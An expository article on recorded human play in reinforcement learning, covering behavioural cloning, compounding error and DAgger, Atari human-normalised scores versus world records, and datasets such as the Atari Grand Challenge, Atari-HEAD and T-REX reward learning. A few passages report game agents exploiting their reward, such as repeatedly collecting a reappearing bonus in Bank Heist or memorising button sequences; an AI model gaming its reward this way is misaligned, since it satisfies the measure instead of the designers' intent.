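# Recorded human play in reinforcement learning environments: baselines, behavioural cloning and alignment research

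## Recorded play and its three uses

Recorded human play is a log of what people saw and did while playing a video game or a simulated task that researchers built. Researchers use these logs to set a human baseline for scoring AI agents, to train agents that copy people, and to study what people want and how they behave. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

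### A small grid game

An example game is played on a five-by-five grid. The player starts in the centre, with a key at the left end of the middle row and a locked door at the right end. The screen shows only the player's square and the eight squares around it. Each turn, the player presses up, down, left or right to move one square. Reaching the door with the key earns one point and ends the game.

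The simulated world, or *environment*, takes an *action* and returns an *observation* and, usually, a *reward*. The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, here the player's square and whether the player holds the key. The observation is only the part that appears on the screen. In the centre square, the screen looks the same on the way to the key and on the way back, so the picture alone does not show which way to go. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot's camera, where a single image does not show how fast the robot is moving. A common remedy is to feed the agent several recent frames at once.

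A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the grid game, a good player's policy puts nearly all the probability on left until the player has the key, and on right afterwards. A *play-through*, which technical papers call a trajectory or an episode, is a record, in order, of one player's observations, actions and any rewards. The shortest successful play-through has six steps (left twice, then right four times), and its rewards are five zeros and a one.

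### What a recording can hold

The most compact recording is a *replay*, which consists of the start state and the player's inputs. For the grid game, these are the opening position and six keystrokes. Anyone who has the game can rerun the inputs to recover every frame, every reward, and the hidden fact of whether the player held the key at each step.

This works only if the game behaves identically each time. If an update moves the key up one square, the same six presses end at a locked door. Games with chance events need a stored seed, the number from which the program derives its random draws. Physics simulators are even more sensitive to updates. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues point out in *Minari* (2026) that the same policy can produce different play-throughs under different versions of the software. They give the example of D4RL, the most widely used benchmark for learning from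 logged data. Its files rely on simulator versions that nobody maintains, and nobody can now regenerate the files exactly.

A recording that pairs frames with actions can be used without a copy of the game. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) wrote a tool that records the screen and keyboard input while a person plays any PC game. Such a recording omits the game's hidden state and usually loses visual detail too. For several games, they shrank frames from 1280 × 720 pixels to 160 × 90, which can make small text and objects disappear.

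Because people take a split second to react, the recorder also pairs each key press with a later frame than the one that prompted it. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend shifting human data by about 100 milliseconds to correct for this. When they matched each action in the shooter *Doom* to the frame 114 milliseconds earlier, their agents scored slightly better. A network trained on the frames can also learn to treat an effect of an action as the signal for it. In *Doom*, for example, firing the plasma weapon leaves a long blue flash on the screen, and the network can learn to fire in response to the flash.

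Video alone is the easiest material to find, since many players publish their games, but it lacks the key presses. In the grid game, two consecutive frames can reveal a step to the left, but not a left press against the outer wall, which changes nothing on the screen. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action came between two frames, can fill in many of the missing key presses.

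### Yardstick, training data, evidence

If newcomers finish the grid game in nine moves on average, those nine moves are a *human baseline* to compare with an agent that needs thirty. Many papers rescale an agent's result into a human-normalised score, where random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%. The baseline depends on who played. For their modern PC games, for example, Kanervisto and colleagues set 100% at the mean score of two people who had each recorded half an hour of play.

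A human baseline requires little more than final scores or move counts, while training a policy on recordings requires the observation and action at every step. The third use, as evidence about people, benefits most from a full replay, which lets a researcher examine what the player knew at each moment and what else they could have done. A player who circles the grid before picking up the key may be exploring, lost or enjoying the walk. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use recordings to infer players' aims, model human partners and check how far an agent's behaviour has drifted from human behaviour.

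### Behavioural cloning

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, treats Dean Pomerleau's 1989 driving experiments as the founding work. Pomerleau recorded camera images and steering angles while driving a vehicle, then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image.

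Write o for an observation, a for the recorded action, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy gives to that action. Training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ log π(a | o),

where the sum runs over every step of every play-through. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the loss Σ −log π(a | o). Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this form of the objective, which is also the basis for training language models to predict text.

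Two recorded steps of the grid game show how the loss behaves. In the centre square, the person pressed left, and a half-trained policy gives left a probability of 0.5, so the loss for that step is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. One square further on, with the key in view, the person pressed left again, and the policy gives left a probability of 0.9, so the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The total is about 0.80, and raising the first probability to 0.8 reduces it to 0.33. The logarithm penalises confident errors heavily, so if the policy had given the first press a probability of only 0.01, the loss for that step alone would have been 4.6.

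The hidden state limits how low the loss can go. The person passes through the centre twice, pressing left the first time and right the second, but the screen looks the same both times. A policy that receives only the current frame can do no better than give each action a probability of 0.5, so the two visits together add at least 1.39 to the loss, however many recordings the training set contains. Half the time, such a policy turns right at the start and reaches the locked door without the key, a situation that never occurs in the recordings.

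A falling loss therefore does not guarantee better play. In Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments, the prediction loss fell throughout training, but the agents' scores barely rose after the first 10 to 50% of training.

### Compounding error

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the data that come next. In a game each action changes the next observation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from cloning can for this reason grow with the square of the length of the task. The reasoning goes as follows, with a cost of at most 1 per step:

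1. On situations that the person visited, the clone picks a different action with probability e per step.
2. Over T steps, the chance of at least one slip is at most e × T.
3. After a slip, the clone may be in a situation that the recordings do not contain. Training put no constraint on its actions there, so in the worst case it errs on every remaining step, of which there are at most T.
4. The expected extra cost can therefore reach e × T × T, or eT².

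In the grid game, all the recorded play is in the middle row. If the clone presses up once by mistake, it enters a row it has no data on, and nothing in its training makes it more likely to return to the middle row than to walk to the corner.

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound eT² is 100, which allows for failure on every step. The exact worst case is milder. A clone that slips with probability 0.01 per step and never recovers has a 37% chance of completing all 100 steps without a slip, and takes about 37 wrong steps on average. If its errors were independent, as in ordinary prediction, it would average one wrong step. Over 200 steps, the averages are about 114 wrong steps without recovery and two with independent errors.

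Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A clone is first trained on recordings. The clone then plays, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action, without taking over the controls. These labelled situations are added to the old data, a new policy is trained on the whole set, and the cycle repeats. The training data therefore comes to include examples of how to recover from the clone's mistakes.

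The extra cost is now at most uTe, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if an expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound in the worked example falls from 100 to 100 × 0.01 = 1. A stray step upward in the grid game adds two moves for a good player, the step itself and the step back, so u is small. If the square above were a pit with no way out, u could be as large as T, and the advantage would disappear. The e in this bound also differs from the e in the cloning bound, since it measures errors on the situations that the learner reaches. It may be harder to fit a simple policy to that wider range.

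Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering. More laps of data did not improve plain cloning, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. Bagnell puts the cloned policy's failures at three to four per lap. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its car never fell off the track.

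This method requires a person who stays available throughout training. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls this impractical in many settings, because the person must give fast, accurate commands for a vehicle that does not respond to those commands. Most of the recordings researchers work with are archives of finished games, which offer no such help.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

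Fourteen years after the original bound, Foster and colleagues showed that cloning from a fixed archive can avoid the bound's dependence on the square of T. The original argument multiplies the chance of any slip (at most eT) by the damage after it (at most T). Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of a slip directly, over whole play-throughs. The clone and the demonstrator pass through the same situations until the clone first departs from what the demonstrator would do, so this chance is the same whichever of them is playing. Training on the logarithmic loss keeps the chance small, with an upper limit that does not depend on T.

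For n recorded play-throughs, N candidate policies and a total reward between 0 and R, the clone's shortfall is at most 8R × log(2N/δ) / n, with probability at least 1 − δ. If every step can earn a point, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows in proportion to T. The grid game is worth one point in total, so its bound does not depend on the game's length.

The result depends on three conditions. The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own. The policy must use the same parameters at every time step, as nearly all modern networks do; with separate parameters for each step, log N grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns. The demonstrator must also be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation. If the demonstrator is not deterministic and there is a reward at every step, the number of play-throughs needed can again grow with the square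 of T, and in that worst case an interactive expert does not help either.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and on the Atari game *Beamrider*. Longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between clone and demonstrator. However, the demonstrators were trained neural networks and the clones had the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex policy and the gap grew.

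Recorded human play fits these conditions poorly. People vary from one attempt to the next and remember things that the current frame does not show, and an archive often mixes many players. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case in which no candidate policy matches the demonstrator. The error of cloning relative to the best candidate then grows with task length again, as does that of any method that adds up a loss step by step. A known estimator avoids this growth but requires too much computation to use in practice.

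Spencer and colleagues describe a middle ground in which the demonstrator occasionally visits every situation the learner might reach. The recordings then contain some recoveries, and a simulator can help reweight the data so that no new labels are needed. On this view, a varied archive that includes clumsy players has a value that an archive of perfect games lacks.

Continuous controls, such as a steering wheel or a joystick, can make compounding errors worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. Robotics researchers often have the policy commit to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*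 (2026) confirms that this reduces compounding errors, and shows that predicting each action from an older observation reduces them just as much.

Kanervisto and colleagues got poor results from behavioural cloning on human recordings of modern games. In the driving game *BeamNG.drive*, the clone covered 477 metres before a collision, compared with 3,525 for people and 28 for random key presses. Compounding error may explain the poor results, but so may the agents' lack of memory, the small images they received and the single hour of data per game.

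### Learning the goal instead of the actions

*Reward learning* means inferring what a person is trying to achieve from their behaviour or judgements, and then training an agent on the inferred goal. Bagnell describes a version called inverse optimal control, which searches for a cost function that would make a planning program behave as the demonstrator did. A goal such as "reach the door with the key" still applies when the agent strays into the top row or the door is in a new place, whereas a cloned policy has no data for either case. The weakness is ambiguity, because the same six moves would also fit a player who only wanted to touch the left wall and then the right one.

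### Shared datasets and their scarcity of people

For years each benchmark stored its recordings in its own format. Minari, an open-source library from the non-profit Farama Foundation, offers a common one. It stores the observations, actions and rewards from each play-through, and marks whether the game ended or only the recording stopped. It can also store the environment's settings, random seeds and required software versions, so that other researchers can rebuild the environment. They can then regenerate the data if the simulator is deterministic and they can rerun the same policy.

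In November 2026 the Minari collection held 338 datasets, with about 350,000 play-throughs and 55 million steps. Younis and colleagues describe only eight as recordings of people. Four of these show a simulated hand doing tasks such as opening a door, and the other four come from 969 demonstrations of web navigation, about 24,000 steps in all. A scripted bot produced 170 datasets, half of the collection. The Atari datasets cover 57 games with ten play-throughs each, all from trained agents.

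Younis and colleagues also ran behavioural cloning on the simulated-hand data and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a reference expert. On the door task, it scored 104 with a trained agent's recordings and 6 with human ones. On the hammer task, the scores were 132 and 15. The agent and human recordings also differ in the amount of data and the skill of the demonstrators, which may explain part of the gap.

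## Atari scores and the single human tester

One of the most widely used human baselines in reinforcement learning comes from a single person. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN (Deep Q-Network), a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen image and the score. They trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. To judge the results, they needed a human score for each game.

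### Two hours of practice per game

The human player was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The average score over those episodes became the human level. The tester used the same emulator (a program that imitates the console) as the agents, and played at the console's normal 60 frames per second. The sound was off because the agents had no sound, and the tester could not pause, save or reload.

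DQN played each game 30 times, also for up to five minutes, from varied starting conditions and with a 5% chance of a random action at each step. Unlike the tester, the network received frames shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels and chose a new action only on every fourth frame. It had also trained on about 38 days of play per game, more than 450 times the tester's two hours.

Mnih and colleagues set the bottom of the scale with a random player that chose a new action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. Letting it choose on every frame instead changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% in only six games.

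Averaging 20 episodes reduces the effect of luck on the tester's score, but it doesn't measure how much people differ. A second tester might have scored half or twice as much. Later papers reused only one number per game from these sessions, and datasets of recorded human Atari play come from other projects.

### From scores to percentages

With the tester as the human baseline, the formula is:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

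In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists scores of 1.7 for random play, 30.5 for the human tester and 385.5 for DQN. DQN's normalised score is its margin over random play divided by the tester's margin, which is 383.8 / 28.8 = 13.33, or 1,333%.

The percentage is large partly because the denominator is small. Each extra point in *Breakout* adds about 3.5 percentage points. The effect is stronger in the basketball game *Double Dunk*, where *Atari-5* (2022) lists −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human. With a gap of only 2.15 points, each extra point adds 47 percentage points, and an agent that drew with its opponent and scored 0 would reach 863%.

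Games where the human tester scored poorly can dominate an average of human-normalised scores. Based on the 2015 table, DQN scored about 730% in *Boxing*, where the human had 12.1 points, and 1.4% in *Asteroids*, where the human had 47,388.7. The mean of the two, about 367%, is far from both scores.

Reference values differ between papers. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists 1.6 for random play and 27.9 for the human on *Breakout*, and with those values the same DQN score would normalise to 1,460%.

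### World records as the reference

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected to claims of superhuman play that rested on this baseline. They took the human world records for 58 Atari games from the website Twin Galaxies and placed them on the usual scale, where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. The records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%, compared with about 200% and 800% for Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN.

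They proposed replacing the tester's score in the formula with the world record. For *Breakout*, which illustrates the effect, *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists a record of 864. The table also includes the score of Agent57, a later DeepMind agent, as reported in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

| *Breakout* player | Score | Tester = 100% | World record = 100% |
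|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Games tester | 30.5 | 100% | 3.3% |
| DQN | 385.5 | 1,333% | 44.5% |
| Agent57 | 790.4 | 2,739% | 91.5% |
| World record | 864 | 2,994% | 100% |

### Time limits, sticky actions and lives

An agent's score also depends on settings that differ from paper to paper. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore combined the new baseline with SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning), a fixed set of rules that builds on 2018 recommendations by Marlos Machado and colleagues.

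The first of these settings is the time limit, which some researchers set at five minutes per game and others at 30. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so it is about six times as high under the longer limit. Several agents had nearly identical *Atlantis* scores because they all ran out of time.

The time limit also affects the comparison with humans. An agent with 30 minutes has an advantage over a tester who had five, at least in games where a player can survive that long, but a handicap against record holders, some of whom played for several hours. SABER has practically no time limit (100 hours), but ends a game after five minutes without any reward. This rule is needed because of emulator bugs. *Battle Zone* could freeze in a state where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point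 nor ended the game.

*Sticky actions* address a different problem. The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent can score highly by memorising a sequence of button presses without reacting to the screen. With sticky actions, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. This soon disrupts a memorised sequence, but a policy that responds to the screen can adjust.

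Many Atari games give the player several lives. Training episodes for DQN and Rainbow ended when the agent lost a life, but test games continued until all lives were gone. The loss-of-life signal helps an agent learn to avoid death, an advantage over agents that must learn this from the score. SABER forbids using the signal and requires the agent to choose among all 18 actions on the console, where earlier work often offered only those that had an effect in the game (four in *Breakout*).

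To measure the effect of these rules, Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, no life signal and all 18 actions. They kept the 30-minute limit and the original 200 million frames of training. Measured against world records, Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% under its original settings to 2.61% under the standardised ones, and the number of games in which it beat the record fell from two to one. The drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. The experiment does not show how much each of the three changes contributed, and most games had only one training run.

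The time limit had less effect on the median. The retrained Rainbow's median score was 2.35% with a five-minute limit, 2.61% with a 30-minute limit and 2.83% with no limit. Without a limit, however, Rainbow beat the record in three games instead of one.

Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, accepts the world-record baseline but wants to keep the 30-minute limit. He argues that an agent should reach a high score quickly, and that in games such as *Kangaroo* an agent can circle forever. The disagreement has no purely technical answer, because scores with and without the limit measure different abilities.

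### Why the agents fell so far short

Part of the gap between the agents' scores and the records came from how the agents trained. To keep learning stable across games, researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In *Bowling*, this made the large reward for a run of strikes worth no more than a single pin, and the agent learned to knock the pins down one by one. In *Bank Heist*, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and spent the whole game collecting it.

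People also start with knowledge the agents lack. In *River Raid*, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while picking it up lets the player continue for longer. A person can guess that fuel is useful, but the agents that Toromanoff and colleagues tested did not discover this and died early. The tester's two hours of practice on each game are therefore not directly comparable with an agent's first two hours, because the tester already understood ladders, skulls and fuel.

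### Average player or record holder

Researchers disagree about what level of play the tester's scores represent. Mnih and colleagues wrote of an "expert human", Toromanoff and colleagues called the same baseline a beginner's, and Fan calls it the human average. None of these labels fits the evidence very well. The tester played games for a living but had only two hours with each one, and one person's scores can't establish a human average.

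There is still a good case for using a practised amateur as the reference. Atari became a benchmark for general competence, meaning the ability to do reasonably well at many different games without special preparation for any of them. A world record is the best score anyone has submitted, often after years of work on one game, so a list of 58 records shows what a group of specialists can do. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues take roughly this position. They concede that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, but keep it as a marker of "reasonable performance".

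One objection to using an amateur as the baseline is that the agents are specialists, since DQN had a separate network for each game and weeks of practice on it. Another is that the tester's score is much harder to match in some games than in others. In *Skiing*, random play scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect run −3,272, so the tester covered 92% of the distance from random to perfect. In *Breakout*, the tester covered only 3.3% of the distance from random to the world record. An agent that scores 100%, matching the tester, is therefore close to perfect in *Skiing* but still far below the world record in *Breakout*.

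Either reference is valid if the claim matches it. A score above 100% on the usual scale means that an agent outscored a games tester who had practised for two hours. Calling the agent "superhuman" would require a comparison with the best players. Neither reference measures how fast a newcomer learns. The recent benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses first-time players for that.

### Agent57 and the records broken since

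Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the tester's score in all 57 games of the standard set. Earlier agents failed completely in a few games, but their high averages hid this. The blog post announcing it, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), illustrates the problem with two imaginary agents on 20 tasks, where 100% is the human level. One scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on eight, for a mean of 240% and a median of 200%. The other scores 150% on every task. The first has the higher mean and median, but only the second reaches the human level on all 20 tasks.

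Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also used a capped score, which counts any result above 100% as 100% and any result below zero as zero. Agent57 averaged 100% on this measure. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, averaged 89.9%. MuZero had the higher uncapped mean, at 5,662% to Agent57's 4,766%, although it outscored the tester in only 51 games.

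Agent57 passed the human level in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion frames to pass it in *Skiing*, which is about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed. Its reported scores are the highest averages it reached at any point in training, a practice that SABER rejects because it favours lucky peaks.

Later agents needed far less training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in *Asteroids*, Agent57 scored about 2,400 after 1 billion frames and 105,000 after 90 billion, while MEME, the newer agent in the paper, scored about 218,000 after 200 million. An agent can therefore score below or above the tester's 47,388.7 depending on when its training stops.

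Agents have been slower to break human world records than to beat the tester. Fan counted at least 35 of the 57 records that no agent had broken. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, reported an agent that broke 22 records after 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. A year later, Fan and colleagues reported one that broke 24 with 1 billion frames. Its mean score on the usual scale was 10,078%, about a hundred times the tester's level, but it fell short of the human record in the other 33 games.

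The 2015 reference scores remain in use. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn a simulation of the game and practise inside it. They trained new policies entirely within the finished simulations and found that these usually did much worse in the real games than the original agents. To compare the losses across 26 games, they divided each loss by the difference between the human and random scores, which they credit to Mnih and colleagues. For *Breakout*, these are again 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for random play. The doubt about "superhuman" does not apply here because the scores are used only to scale the losses, but a modest change can still look large in a game where the human and random scores are close.

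## Copying Atari players and inferring their goals

The sessions behind the 2015 human baseline produced only one number per game, which is too little to train an agent to play as people do. For *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues built a website to record whole play-throughs, where anyone could play Atari games in a browser. Two progress bars compared the player's performance with the best human result and with DQN's.

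### Recording players through the browser

The site ran a deterministic Atari emulator written in JavaScript and stored each game as a replay, which the researchers later reran to produce every frame, reward and score. The method excludes games played with a paddle, such as *Breakout* and *Pong*, because the controller's noisy signal is almost impossible to reproduce exactly.

The replays also had two faults. The browser emulator drew its picture a few pixels off from the standard research emulator, and the first frames could show a far too high score because the console's memory had not yet settled. Kurin and colleagues corrected both and dropped all games that ended with a score of zero.

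Their dataset has 2,367 play-throughs, or about 9.7 million frames and 45 hours of play. It covers five games: *Space Invaders*, *Q\*bert*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Video Pinball* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. They range from *Video Pinball*, which DQN played much better than people, to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze with few rewards where DQN scored nothing. The players' skill varied widely, with scores in *Q\*bert* from 25 to 41,425.

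### Does it help to drop the weak players?

Kurin and colleagues used this variety to test how much the demonstrators' skill matters. For each game they trained one agent on all the play-throughs and three others on the best 50%, 25% and 5% by final score. The table gives each agent's average score over 100 plays.

| Game | All data | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 5% | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
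| *Space Invaders* | 125 | 90 | 127 | 144 | 156 |
| *Q\*bert* | 146 | 127 | 179 | 545 | 162 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 250 | 308 | 271 | 418 | 211 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,823 | 11,216 | 24,351 | 17,775 | 30,368 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 7 | 4 | 22 | 36 | 0 |

In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on all the data did no better than random play, while the one trained on the top 5% scored more than three times as much. Kurin and colleagues conclude that data from a few skilled players is more useful than data from many weak ones. Training on the top 5% produced the best agent in four of the five games, but the trend is uneven, and in *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball* no agent beat random button presses, whichever players it learned from.

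Kurin and colleagues trained these agents with the offline part of DQfD (Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations), a DeepMind method. DQfD learns from the rewards in a recording as well as the actions, so the agents were not behavioural clones.

### Demonstrations combined with reward

DQN and its successors learn an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. In training, each value moves towards the reward just received plus the highest value in the next state.

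This rule works badly on recordings alone. A person tries only a few of the possible actions in each state, so the network's values for the others are guesses. If a guess is too high, the rule takes it as the state's highest value, and the error spreads to all the states that lead there. An agent that plays for itself would try the action and correct the guess, but an agent trained only on a fixed archive cannot.

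Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, therefore added a *margin loss* for every recorded step:

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

Here h is the action the human took, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the network values the human's action at least 0.8 higher than each alternative. Suppose a player in the grid game has the key and presses right in the centre square. The network values right at 1.0, up at 0.9 and the other two actions at 0. The largest term in the brackets is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the loss is 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7. Once training has lowered the value for up from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss is zero.

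The margin loss alone would make the agent imitate the player, but it would not tie the value of one state to the value of the next, so the agent could not use the values as a starting point for learning from reward. DQfD therefore combines it with a Q-learning loss, which does link them. It also counts rewards over ten steps at a time, so that the values of earlier states reflect later rewards sooner. The agent then begins to play and adds its own experience to the recordings in memory, which are never overwritten. The margin loss still applies only to the human steps. Kurin and colleagues' agents did not go on to learn from their own play.

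Hester and colleagues also took the logarithm of the reward instead of clipping it as earlier agents did, so a reward of 25,000 in *Private Eye* still counts for more than a reward of 10.

One person played each of 42 games between three and twelve times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. During the first million steps of its own play, DQfD outscored a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the person's best play-through in 14 games. An agent trained only to imitate the recordings did worse than the person in every game.

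The recordings helped most in games where rewards are rare, but a large gap between the agent and the person remained in those games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQfD scored 4,740 points, more than any earlier deep reinforcement learning agent in the comparison, while the person scored 32,300 in their worst recorded game. Hester and colleagues suggest that people may rely on information that the agent does not receive. In most games, the imitating network could not fully predict the person's actions, even on the recordings it had trained on.

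### Slowed-down play and eye tracking

Some of those unpredictable actions may be late. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, put human reaction time in such games at about 250 to 300 milliseconds. In their *Breakout* example, the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, and the player presses left 287 milliseconds (17 frames) too late and loses a life. The recording therefore pairs "left" with the wrong frame.

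To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues made the game pause at every frame until the player acted. Holding down a key ran the game continuously at 20 frames per second, a third of the normal speed. Four amateurs who knew the games played a total of 117 hours across 20 games, mostly in 15-minute sessions with rests in between.

The slower pace also raised the human scores. In *Breakout*, the players averaged 439.7 points in 15-minute sessions, more than DQN and about 14 times the score of the games tester who set the usual human baseline. A longer session equalled the world record. The tester had less time per game and perhaps less practice, so the slower pace does not explain the whole difference. But Zhang and colleagues argue that slowed-down play is the fairer comparison, since the game also pauses while DQN chooses an action.

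An eye tracker recorded where the players looked, 1,000 times per second. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict this gaze and used its predictions to highlight parts of the image for a second network, a behavioural clone. With this highlighting, the clone predicted the players' actions about 7% more accurately on average, and its game score rose in 19 of the 20 games, by an average of 115%.

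If the 115% average is a plain mean over the 20 games, about half of it comes from *Breakout*, where a 1% gain in accuracy came with a 1,138% gain in score. In *Space Invaders*, a 9% gain in accuracy came with a gain in score of less than half a percent. Better prediction of human actions is a poor guide to better play, as was the falling loss in Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments.

The pauses also show which situations people find hard. In *Frostbite*, a player took 217 milliseconds and one glance to decide in a simple position, and 1,158 milliseconds and a series of glances in a complicated one. Researchers still use the dataset to study how people make decisions. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) trains networks to predict the players' actions with and without gaze, peripheral vision and past frames, to estimate how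 much each contributes to their decisions.

### What plain cloning achieved on the same recordings

Kanervisto and colleagues ran ordinary behavioural cloning on both datasets. In *Q\*bert*, a clone trained on all the Atari Grand Challenge players barely beat random play. Training on the best 5% of play-throughs, with each action matched to the image from five frames earlier, raised the score to 9,692. This is 41% of the way from random play to the average score of those top players.

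The score of 545 in the original experiment came from the best 5% of the same source. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kanervisto and colleagues had a larger copy of the dataset (1,136 *Q\*bert* play-throughs instead of 659) and report their best result across several settings. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the training method, as well as the players, limited the original agents' scores.

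The best correction for reaction time was five frames (83 milliseconds) for three of the five games in the Atari Grand Challenge, which people played at full speed. It was two frames (33 milliseconds) for two of the three games tested from Atari-HEAD, where the game paused during play. Pausing therefore removed most of the delay. In *Video Pinball*, no correction helped, and the clone again scored below random play.

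Clones trained on very small datasets sometimes did nearly as well as those trained on large ones. The two best *Ms. Pac-Man* play-throughs, 1% of the frames, produced a clone that scored 515, compared with 774 for the full dataset. In *Space Invaders*, a clone trained on the two best play-throughs matched one trained on the full dataset. *Q\*bert* was the exception, as its score dropped sharply when the dataset was smaller than the top 5%.

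A high score is also an incomplete measure of a good demonstrator. In a *Doom* task where the player collects medical kits to stay alive, three people achieved the highest possible score in every recorded game, but their clones averaged from 4 to 11 points, depending on which person they copied. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute this to differences in playing style. One possible reason is compounding error, since a clone's mistakes would do more harm in a style that leaves little room for them.

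### A reward learned from ranked play

An agent that imitates only the best players copies fewer mistakes, but it is still trained to reproduce their play. Reward learning could do better if it recovered the players' goals. Standard methods, however, search for a reward under which the recorded play looks nearly optimal, so an agent trained on that reward earns little extra for playing better than the recordings.

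Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start instead from play-throughs ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), looks for a reward that explains the ranking. It needs only the frames and the ranking, without the players' actions. For most Atari games, it works as follows:

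1. Take two play-throughs, A and B, where B has the higher rank. Cut an equally long snippet of 50 to 100 observations from each, with B's snippet starting no earlier in the game than A's.
2. A neural network assigns a reward to every observation. Add these up to get a total for each snippet, R(A) and R(B).
3. Compute the probability that B is better as exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)), and adjust the network to reduce the negative logarithm of this probability.
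4. After training on 6,000 such pairs, use the network's output as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

If the totals are 1 for A and 2 for B, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A reward of zero everywhere would make any recording look optimal, but it fits a ranking badly because it makes all totals equal.

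The agent can exceed the demonstrators if the network has learned to reward a feature that can keep improving beyond the best recording. In *Breakout*, the network gave high rewards to screens with many bricks missing, so an agent could earn more by clearing more bricks than any demonstrator had. Brown and colleagues blacked out the score and the number of lives because the network might otherwise have learned to read them.

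In the main Atari experiment, the demonstrators were partly trained agents. Given 12 play-throughs per game, T-REX's best of three training runs outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In *Breakout*, for instance, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. T-REX scored nothing in the eighth game, *Hero*, a maze game with several objectives.

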